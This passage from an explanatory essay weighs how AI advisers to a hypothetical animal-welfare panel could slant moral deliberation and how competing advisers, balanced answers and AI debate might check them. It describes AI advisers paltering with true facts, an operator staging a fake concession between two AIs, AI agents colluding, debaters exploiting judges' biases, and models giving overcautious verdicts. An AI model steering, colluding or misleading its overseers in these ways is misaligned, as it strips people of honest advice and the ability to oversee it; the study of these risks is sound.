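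An accuracy rule would help the animal panel much less than it helps with conspiracy theories. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the conspiracy theories false, so a model that sticks to accurate evidence will find more against them than for them. On the panel's question, an adviser could argue for 20 or for 80 with accurate facts about hens and food bills. The rule also wouldn't cover the adviser's claims about how much hens matter. Costello and colleagues left value judgements out of their accuracy scores because there was nothing concrete to verify.

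Accurate facts can mislead people even about conspiracies. When the standard GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory without the accuracy rule, belief still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The researchers call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The adviser that gave correct figures about hens but left out the food bills did the same.

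### CONSIDER

Values can't be fact-checked, so the natural way to test a moral argument is to hear from someone who rejects it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave three reasons for listening to such people. They may be right. They may be wrong but hold part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if they are entirely wrong, answering them helps people understand their own view better, which otherwise becomes "dead dogma".

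Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, turned Mill's argument into a prototype called CONSIDER. It covers bitterly disputed topics such as abortion, immigration and war. A panel member who used it to discuss animals would go through five stages:

1. She chooses a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether farmers may keep hens in cages.
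2. An AI asks what she believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary for her to correct or confirm.
3. A separate AI uses the summary to write a profile of an opponent, including the opponent's core values, the commitments they would not give up and their main reason for rejecting her view.
4. Another AI argues with her from this profile and tries to work out whether they disagree about facts or about values.
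5. Further AIs analyse the conversation and show her where the two sides agreed, which moral concerns came up, and how willing she was to admit uncertainty.

The third stage is meant to limit sycophancy. An AI that improvised its opposing arguments might gradually adopt the member's wording and assumptions, until it was defending little more than the reverse of her own view. The written profile gives it a stable position to defend.

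Hohnen-Ford and colleagues want people to understand their own values and where others disagree with them. They don't count it as a success if people become more moderate, because someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to the AI.

Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and discussed what could go wrong. Users might hold their views more firmly when challenged, treat the conversation as a contest, or come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people. The opponents might also represent only a narrow range of moral views. Nobody has yet tested whether CONSIDER helps people understand their values or whether it would protect them from a slanted adviser. It can't search for evidence, so it might miss a false figure about hens.

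The panel's scale creates a further problem, because a member at 55 has opponents on both sides. If CONSIDER always gave her an opponent who favoured 90, it could push her upwards while appearing to challenge her fairly. The ministry could choose the opponent's side at random.

### Who writes the other side?

The main weakness of all these designs is that the adviser, or another copy of the same model, chooses and words the counterarguments. An adviser that wanted the panel to reach 80 could present the case for 20 as the view that animals don't matter because they can't talk. Members would believe they had heard both sides. Mill anticipated this problem when he argued that people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them, and not only from their own teachers, who present the arguments along with refutations.

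An adviser's case for the opposing view may be weak even if nobody intends it to be. *POW* (2025) reports that most of the language models audited were unwilling or unable to argue for certain political positions, including authoritarian ones. Similarly, a model that had learned to condemn cruelty to animals might argue poorly for intensive farming.

People who hold a view can usually tell a weak argument for it from a weak statement of a good one, but panel members may not be able to. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans where they stood on divisive issues and how much they approved of AI answers about those issues. The researchers scored approval from 0 to 1, with *s*₁ as one side's average and *s*₂ as the other's. They first excluded any answer if another had higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the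 other. Of the remaining answers, they called the one with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, the most neutral.

An answer with one short paragraph for each side won this test on 12 of 20 issues. Its average approval was 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. People gave about 0.75 to an answer that argued for their side and less than 0.5 to one that argued against it, so presenting both sides lowered approval surprisingly little compared with arguing for the reader's side.

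But a group's approval of how an adviser presents its case does not protect against steering, and neither do the even-handedness scores that developers publish. Approval also depends on how the question is worded. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a test asking whether a whole answer represents one person's view often favours one-sided answers. So the ministry should ask the meat producers' association only whether it would itself use the argument in the paragraph that puts its case. The ministry should ask the animal charity the same question about the opposing paragraph, and the adviser would have to show both paragraphs word for word.

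Auditors could also check whether an adviser leaves out opposing views or invents them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of people's actual views that an answer includes, and validity as the share of the answer's views that people actually hold. Suppose the ministry finds ten common positions on farm animals, and the adviser presents eight positions, six of which are on the list. Its coverage is 6/10. Its validity is 6/8, since two of its positions are not on the list and may be straw men.

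### False balance and length

False balance means presenting two sides as equally well supported when they are not. If official figures show that most hens live indoors, an adviser that gave equal space to the claim that most live outdoors would mislead the panel. Stray and colleagues avoided this by choosing disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and leaving out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. The ministry could similarly require an opposing case only when the adviser weighs considerations or recommends something. Where experts disagree about a fact, such as whether fish can suffer, the adviser should report how their opinions are divided.

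Some people see false balance in moral questions too. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percentage points lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. The researchers attributed this gap to the balanced answer including the other side's case.

Somebody must also decide which moral views deserve a paragraph. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks who gets to define a "reasonable" view, and proposes that models speak from particular social positions instead of listing opinions. For the panel, these positions might include those of a hen farmer, a vet and a parent on a low income. The arguments would be more concrete, but this approach would favour views that already have supporters.

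Balanced answers also take longer to read. A member who asks 40 questions and gets 200 words each time reads 8,000 words. If the adviser adds a 200-word restatement and a 200-word opposing case to every answer, she has to read 24,000, and she will probably start skipping. It would be better for the adviser to add them only to recommendations and repeat them once before the vote.

Counterarguments and alternative framings would offset much of an accidental slant if their wording were approved. A deliberately slanted adviser could show the approved text but answer a member's follow-up questions about it badly, so a second AI or a human devil's advocate should present the last opposing case before the vote. But an adviser far more persuasive than any human might spend the preceding weekends convincing members that human devil's advocates weren't worth listening to.

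## Does consulting several competing advisers prevent steering?

An adviser would find it harder to discredit its critics if panel members had consulted those critics from the first weekend. Suppose the ministry offers two advisers, one from the animal charity and one from the meat producers' association. The charity's adviser gives a member accurate figures about hens but leaves out food bills. When she asks the producers' adviser the same question, it brings up food bills because the association built it to protect sales. She may get the full case by consulting both, though neither provides it alone.

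Volkman and Gabriels want several advisers for a different reason. In *AI Moral Enhancement*, they argue that a single oracle makes sense only if people already know many things about morality that they are still working out. They propose a set of AI discussion partners, each with a point of view learned from a different wisdom tradition. A panel member might put her question to a Buddhist adviser, then to a Kantian one and a Confucian one. If they disagree, she can't simply obey, so she has to keep thinking for herself. But somebody has to choose the traditions, and a list that included Jainism, which forbids harming animals, would give hens a stronger advocate than one that did not.

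### Interested experts

The most relevant economic model of advice from experts who have a stake in the listener's decision is Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The expert decides in advance what he will reveal in each circumstance. The listener knows this policy and draws the correct conclusions from whatever he reveals, but he can still steer her by choosing what to reveal.

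A second expert with the opposite interest doesn't necessarily help. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a courtroom example in which two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor presents nothing, because a judge who knows only that proportion will convict everyone. The defence lawyer presents evidence that makes all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones look alike. Anyone in that group is as likely to be innocent as guilty, so the judge acquits them all, because she resolves ties in the defendant's favour. She is wrong about a third of all defendants, as often as if she had convicted everyone.

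Each lawyer planned without taking the other into account. If the prosecutor had known the defence's policy, he would have gained by producing evidence against the guilty half. So opposing advisers protect a listener best when each responds to what the other leaves out. Two advisers developed separately for the mass market might not do this. The ministry could let the charity and the association study each other's advisers, and revise their own, before the panel meets.

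Adding an opposing adviser can help the listener even when the total effort spent on persuasion stays the same. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026), a single expert with the whole budget for sending reports tells the listener just enough to make listening worthwhile, which leaves her no better off than if she had ignored him. In some, but not all, of the model's stable outcomes, splitting the same budget between two opposed experts makes her better off, because the second supplies reports that the first would have held back.

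### A market of slanted advisers

As their main result, Collina and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, competing advisers can serve a user almost as well as an adviser whose goals exactly match hers, even if none of the competing advisers is trustworthy.

Their example is a doctor who consults medical advisers sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are three drugs, each made by a different company. Every company wants patients to do well but gets an extra benefit *b* when the doctor prescribes its own drug. Averaged over the three companies, the extra benefit is *b*/3 whichever drug she picks, so the average of their aims is the doctor's own aim plus a constant. This works only if all the relevant companies take part. If the best treatment were an old drug that nobody sponsored, every adviser would have a reason to play it down.

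To state the condition in general, let *u*(*a*, *y*) be how good action *a* is for the user when the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be how good it is for company *i*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none negative and together equal to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every possible state of the facts

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*.

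In other words, some weighted average of the companies' aims stays within *ε* of the user's aim, apart from a constant, and nobody needs to know the weights.

Suppose a panel member's informed view would be 40, the charity wants 55 and the association wants 25. Suppose also that for all three, the loss is the square of the distance between the panel's figure and the one they prefer. With equal weights, the two organisations' average loss for any figure *a* is (*a* − 40)² + 225. This is the member's own loss plus a constant, so the opposite slants cancel and *ε* is zero.

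Now suppose that both organisations built their advisers on models that take ordinary uses of animals for granted, which lowers both targets by 20 points, to 35 and 5. Every weighted average of the two then lies between 5 and 35, so no weighting can reach 40. The advisers would still catch each other's omissions about prices and housing, but neither would question the assumption they share.

The proof starts from a stable outcome (a Nash equilibrium), in which no company can do better by changing its adviser while the others keep theirs. No company would therefore gain by switching to the adviser that serves the user perfectly, so the weighted average of their payoffs would not rise either. Because that average tracks the user's own payoff, the switch could benefit her by at most 2*ε*, which means she is already doing nearly as well as she would with a perfect adviser.

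This reasoning requires the switch to have much the same effect whichever company makes it. The paper's three main theorems secure this in different ways:

- The user talks to all the advisers and then takes the best action given what she has learned. The result holds if a perfect adviser could have taught her which action was best, since she would take that action whoever taught it to her.
- The user is less than perfectly rational. She reports her beliefs honestly and chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but doesn't always choose the best. Here the guarantee is somewhat weaker, and what she knows must overlap with what the advisers know, so that neither is useless without the other.
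- The user tries out all the advisers and then relies only on the one that serves her best on average. This guarantee needs no further assumption about who knows what.

To check whether the condition is realistic, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 moral scenarios as an "everyday person" would, and treated the scores as the user's values. The imperfect advisers were the same model given 100 rewordings of its instructions. The best weighted combination of all 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. With real people's film ratings in place of the moral scores, the reduction was 71 to 75%. A plain average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser, so a panel could not rely on averaging its advisers' figures to get this benefit. In simulated markets with up to six advisers, the user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees,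 and adding a second adviser usually helped her a lot.

The moral experiment is poor evidence about shared slants because a single model played the user and all her advisers. The theorems assume that the companies reach an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute, and that they cannot change their advisers once the user has seen them. Collina and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that training a model is slow and expensive. But an operator can rewrite an adviser's hidden instructions overnight, as somebody did with Grok.

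### When the user's values are the question

A more serious gap for moral deliberation is that the theorems take *u* as fixed. The doctor knows that she wants her patients to recover and lacks only the facts about drugs. By the second weekend, a panel member may know most of the facts about hens but still be deciding how much their suffering should count, so she wants the advisers to help her find *u*.

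An adviser can therefore pass the test by changing her values, because the test uses those values as its standard. If the producers' adviser persuades her that 25 is the right figure, her aim then matches the association's exactly, and putting all the weight on that adviser makes *ε* zero. She would also report that the adviser had served her very well.

One repair is to follow Tarsney and define *u* as what she would want if fully informed. The condition then makes sense, but she can't use the third theorem's method because she can't tell which adviser serves values she has not yet worked out. If her informed view is a range from 35 to 60, competition between the advisers also does not determine where in that range she ends up.

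A panel also has a hundred members with different values. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users. If companies can give each user a different adviser, a similar condition guarantees that every user does about as well as they would with a perfect adviser that had only the information all the companies share. If each company must offer everyone the same adviser, that condition isn't enough, and the advisers may reveal almost nothing useful. A company might withhold a fact that would help every user because it dislikes how some of them would use that fact.

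The researchers tested their conditions on survey data, with demographic groups standing in for the users and language models for the companies. Weighted combinations of the models matched the groups' opinions fairly well, although some groups were harder to match. Errors were about 40% larger for the stricter condition, under which a common adviser also works.

This supports letting advisers adapt to each member, but only if competition stops them from exploiting what they know about her. Also, each user in the model decides for herself, whereas the panel makes one recommendation for everybody. A company that cares only about the panel's average could concentrate on the twenty members who are easiest to sway.

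### How independent are AI advisers?

Collina and colleagues show that the weighted-average condition will probably hold if many developers aim at the user's values and their errors are independent. With 101 possible answers and ten possible states of the facts, their formula gives 531 advisers as enough for a 95% chance of coming within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, though fewer might be enough. The panel will have far fewer than 531 advisers, and their errors are unlikely to be independent.

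*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. One model from Google and another from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

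*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. AI judges grading other models gave higher marks to those similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. So if the ministry had an AI pick the best advisers for the panel, the AI might pick several that shared its own slants.

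A simple formula converts shared errors into an effective number of advisers. Let *r* be the average correlation between two advisers' errors, which is 0 if one adviser's errors reveal nothing about another's and 1 if they always err together. If each adviser's error has variance *σ*², the average of *n* advisers has variance *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Independent advisers would achieve the same with only

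*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

of them. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent advisers. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors could not raise that number above 1.3. Spiro gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5 independent advisers.

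Two other studies tested models as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how two sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had newer models choose the better of two answers.

| Panel | Models | *r* | Effective number | Upper limit |
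|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting (Spiro) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Six leading and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

Unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better, and more sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

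None of these numbers applies directly to the animal panel, because all the tasks had an accepted answer. Forecasting may also exaggerate the problem, because two forecasters who sensibly give an event a 70% chance will both make the same error through bad luck if it doesn't happen. But the formula understates the problem in another way. Calculating a correlation removes each model's average error, so it ignores any lean that all the models share on every question. Spiro's three models all overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that lean.

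*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives an example of such a lean. Three models had to decide whether a conditional statement about cuts to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, should count as true. The correct answer was yes. All three noticed that the estimated cuts passed the $800 billion threshold, but they answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. They had the right evidence and had not influenced each other, yet they all made the same overcautious reading, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that every model makes.

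The closest evidence on values comes from *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which tested five American and five Chinese models on 3,000 real dilemmas from Reddit. For each dilemma, the models chose among actions that each expressed a different value, such as security, achievement or care for others. The models' profiles of how often they chose each value were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Between pairs of people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

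These correlations can't go into the formula, because they compare overall priorities rather than errors. They also somewhat exaggerate the contrast with people, because each person answered only about a hundred questions, so chance affected people's profiles more. People's average profile correlated with the models' at 0.99, so the models' priorities were not strange, but ten models were like ten copies of one average person. Similarly, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that ten values made up 82% of the values that models mentioned when explaining moral judgments, but only 35% of those that people mentioned. A council of several models came closer to the spread of human opinion than any single model did, but a substantial gap remained.

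The Buddhist and Kantian advisers in Volkman and Gabriels's proposal may not be very distinct if developers make them by giving one model different instructions. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, models were good at picking the action that matched a given value, but did up to 6.6% worse when they had to act as a person who held it. An adviser that learned from a tradition's own texts and teachers might be more distinct.

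Consulting advisers from different companies is clearly not enough. Mixing large and small models raised the effective number in Hossain and colleagues' tests, but on one of the two datasets the three leading models still gave more accurate majority verdicts than the mixed panel. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to choose advisers by compressing two models' answers to the same prompts into one file. If this saves little space, the models probably write in different ways. Panels of five models chosen for this difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels. The gain is modest, and nobody has shown that it carries over to moral questions. Repeating the deliberation with a second adviser would also be uninformative if that adviser shared the first one's assumptions.

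### How people use several advisers

Even independent advisers protect a panel only if its members use their advice well. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to predict facts about strangers, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants made a first guess, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then decided. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

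People were more accurate when they consulted three AIs rather than one, but five brought no further gain. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much, including when the AIs were wrong. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging which advice to follow.

The first of these effects resembles the conformity in Solomon Asch's classic experiment, where people who heard everyone around them give the same wrong answer to an easy question went along with it in 37% of trials. This effect makes a shared slant more dangerous for the animal panel, because members may treat agreement among five advisers as strong confirmation even when the advisers share an assumption and so provide little more evidence than one.

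Groups of AIs may affect people differently on moral questions. Tsuchiya and Baba cite an earlier study of social issues suggesting that larger groups of AIs can provoke resistance or polarisation, and that people may not treat agreement among AIs as a sign of reliability. The ministry could limit any pressure by having members write down a figure before they consult anyone and showing them the advisers' arguments without a tally of their conclusions.

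An AI can also influence people by appearing to be persuaded itself. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan chat with an AI that urged them to eat more healthily. In some groups, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and raised doubts. When Yuu accepted the advice in the third exchange, people changed their attitudes more than when they talked to the persuader alone, and the effect was largest if they had first had a friendly chat with Yuu. When Yuu stayed unconvinced, people changed their attitudes less.

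The technique would be easy to copy, although the moral status of hens is more contentious than eating regular meals. An operator who controlled two of the panel's advisers could have one of them argue for 30, weaken over several weekends and then concede that 80 was right. Members would think they had watched an honest argument. The ministry should therefore find out who controls each adviser, and count advisers under the same control as one. A permanent dissenter would help counter such a performance, but might also discourage members from changing their minds when they had good reason to.

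### Could the advisers collude?

Competition also fails if the advisers coordinate on a misleading answer instead of exposing each other's omissions. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, argues that people can prevent this even when the AIs are far more capable than people. He expects collusion to be easiest among a few similar AIs that communicate freely, observe each other over many rounds, and can succeed even if some of them refuse to join in. Designers can reverse these conditions by using many different systems with opposed jobs, restricting communication between them, giving them no memory of earlier questions, and rewarding critics for finding faults, so that one defector is enough to stop the collusion. Drexler thinks designers would want most of these features anyway because they improve the answers.

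Sceptics reply that if twenty AIs much more intelligent than people could all do better by cooperating, they would probably find a way to do so that their designers had not imagined. They might not need to exchange messages, because each could predict what the others would do. This would be easiest for copies of one model. Defenders of Drexler's approach answer that a designer can treat copies as a single source, and that even if AIs would collude under some arrangements, it doesn't follow that they would collude under all of them. Nobody has tested the systems that both sides are describing, but there is some evidence about today's AIs. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

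The research on correlated errors weakens Drexler's case, because AIs from different companies may be less diverse than his design requires. His design also relies on a defector being able to show people that the others misled them. This should work for a false figure about hen housing, which members can check. But if four advisers argue for 80 and one argues for 40, members can't look up which is right about how much hens matter, and they may well side with the four.

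Using advisers from organisations with opposed interests protects the panel better than using advisers of different brands. If the organisations' aims average out to the members' own, any joint plan that makes members worse off must also make at least one organisation worse off. The charity and the association could therefore agree to mislead the panel only if one compensated the other, perhaps with a favour on another issue. This doesn't protect members against AI advisers that have aims of their own. If the panel's principles about animals might later apply to machines, the charity's adviser and the association's could both have a stake in the same conclusion.

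## Do people judge better when two AIs argue opposite sides?

A panel member who consults the charity's adviser and the producers' adviser separately has to notice for herself what each has left out. In a debate, each AI sees what the other tells her and can object at once. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The game has four rules:

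1. Two AIs see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
4. One AI's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by letting a mistake pass.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the paper's example, a person asks two AIs where to go on holiday and judges their answers. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first AI points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. She doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand, because each AI has a reason to tell her what the other left out. An AI that lies also has to defend every part of its story, while its opponent needs to find only one flaw.

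Unlike lawyers, the AIs can choose what to argue for. They can give the same answer, or argue that nobody can settle the question. Most later experiments removed this choice by assigning one AI the right answer and the other a wrong one.

### Checking one step of a long argument

Suppose the country has 1,024 hen farms, and adviser A says that 1.2 million hens died on them last year. Adviser B thinks this is false. A panel member can't read 1,024 sets of records, so A must give one total for the first 512 farms and another for the rest. She checks only that the two add up to 1.2 million. If the overall figure is false, at least one of the two totals must be false. B picks the total it disputes, and A has to split that one in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single farm, whose records she can read. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

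They express the judge's advantage in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources that solving them takes. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be 1 if the judge accepts an answer to question *q* after A's statement *x* and B's reply *y*. A wins if some statement survives every possible reply:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

More turns of debate can let a judge settle harder problems. A judge limited to fairly short calculations can solve problems in the class P by herself, and those in NP if someone shows her a solution to check. With perfect debaters, she could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes working out who should win a long game of Go. This result assumes the judge never makes a mistake and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

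In a small test, two AIs disagreed about which digit a picture showed, and a simple image classifier judged after seeing six pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its digit beforehand, but only 74.4% if it didn't, because the liar could then change its answer. The ministry should likewise make each debating adviser commit to a figure at the start.

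### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments with human judges had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about long texts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported better results when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in those consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported accuracy of up to 88% in debates with human judges who could not see the text. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues let AI judges see everything the debaters saw, the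 judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone. This result is relevant to the animal panel because its members can read the same studies as their advisers.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. They recruited 507 non-experts across five versions of the experiment, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about their topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Neither had access to hidden text. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after the debate.

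Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.028). Consultancy barely changed accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judges who read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic were right 58.4% of the time, a result that could be due to chance.

These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than you would expect from 507 judges. The percentages are consistent with a debate group of 92 people, which is too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than chance. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%, while the consultancy group started just above it. Switching answers at random would have moved the debate group towards 50%, so regression to the mean may explain part of its gain.

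Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgements about Covid-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 Americans as judges, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half sceptical of them. The judges assessed 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, citing scientific sources, and the judges could question them. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

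Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The difference was largest among people with mainstream views, who abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Sceptics' final accuracy was 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

The average for consultancy hides a large split, because the consultant defended the wrong answer about half the time. The paper's breakdown implies that people ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the truth, and in 37% when it defended a falsehood. If *h* is the share of questions on which an adviser is right, consulting it alone does as well as debate when

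0.84*h* + 0.37(1 − *h*) = 0.70,

which gives *h* ≈ 0.7. On these figures, an adviser that is right more than about 70% of the time would serve people better alone than as one side of a debate. Debate is therefore most useful when the ministry has real doubts about its adviser.

AI judges would be cheaper than human ones, but their record is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop might be due to chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues got better results with AI judges that imitated their human participants. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the participants.

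### Debating a moral question

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, which the animal panel does not have. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone might trust debate to establish whether a picture shows a cat or a dog but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They wondered whether argument could move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with.

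The closest experiment used only AI judges. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked each question several times and in different words, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. The models then debated each other, sometimes arguing against their own beliefs. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their beliefs. However, when another AI compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

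The 2025 paper presents the first finding as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But on a moral question, the advantage goes to the view the debater already holds, whether or not it is right. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may also have shared the debaters' opinions. It gave the same verdict on a dilemma about 85% of the time, regardless of which models argued or which side each took. So if both advisers accept ordinary uses of animals without question, the one defending those uses may well win for that reason alone.

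When the models had a description of the judge's outlook, they also tended to choose the side that would suit the judge. If the ministry lets its advisers choose their answers, it should tell them nothing about the members.

A debate on the panel might include the following claims, with adviser A arguing for 60 and adviser B for 30.

| Claim | What the panel member can do |
|---|---|
| A: Better housing would save 200,000 hens a year. | Look up the study behind the figure. |
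| B: It would cost a family of five £40 a year. | Check the price rise and multiply 4 pence by 1,000 eggs. |
| A: Hens suffer in cages much as dogs would. | Find out how far experts agree, though she can't settle it herself. |
| A: You condemn cruelty to dogs, so you should condemn cages. | Check whether this follows from views she really holds. |
| B: We owe more to poor families than to hens. | Consult her own judgement. |
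| A: The hens' gain outweighs the families' loss. | Decide how much weight to give each. |

Debate helps her check the claims about numbers. If A's figure comes from a trial on twelve farms, B will tell her. Debate also helps with the argument about dogs, because B can ask whether the same principle would forbid poisoning rats in a grain store. If it would, and she can't accept that result, she has learned that the principle is too strong for her.

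Whether we owe more to families than to hens is a different kind of question. The advisers can describe cases that make this seem more or less plausible, and the one with the more moving cases may win even if neither has told a lie the other could refute. Splitting the argument into parts doesn't help either. A wrong total must contain a wrong part, but a member could accept every fact and principle adviser A mentions and still reject 60 because she weighs them differently. Irving and colleagues note that debate can combine separate considerations through a simple operation such as addition, but perhaps not in general.

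The ministry should therefore ask members to judge each disputed fact, not which adviser won. It could then end the debate and let members answer the remaining questions of value themselves. This would stop them from trusting an adviser's view on how much hens matter just because it was right about egg prices.

### Arguments too tangled to check

In the farm example, B had to know which half of the farms contained the error. But B might know only that the total can't be right, perhaps because it doesn't fit the amount of feed that farmers bought. If B guesses the wrong half, A wins with a false figure.

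When people debated physics problems, those defending wrong answers could often make long arguments that their opponents knew were flawed but couldn't find the mistake in. A long, correct argument from an honest debater looks much the same to a judge, because in both cases one side insists that there must be a mistake somewhere and the other denies it.

Long moral arguments are vulnerable to this too. If an argument has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A member who checked three steps and found them convincing would have learned little about the rest. This is one way an adviser could produce what Dai fears, a wrong argument that nobody can fault.

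Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a partial remedy in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*. One AI breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, not locate the flaw. The method requires a stable conclusion, one that small errors in those estimates don't overturn. A conclusion that depended on whether fish have a 10% or a 12% chance of feeling pain would not be stable. A simpler protection is to accept only arguments short enough for members to check in full, although some true conclusions have no short argument.

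### Debaters who exploit the judge

A debater can also win by appealing to a judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring (making early information dominate later judgement). These techniques shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

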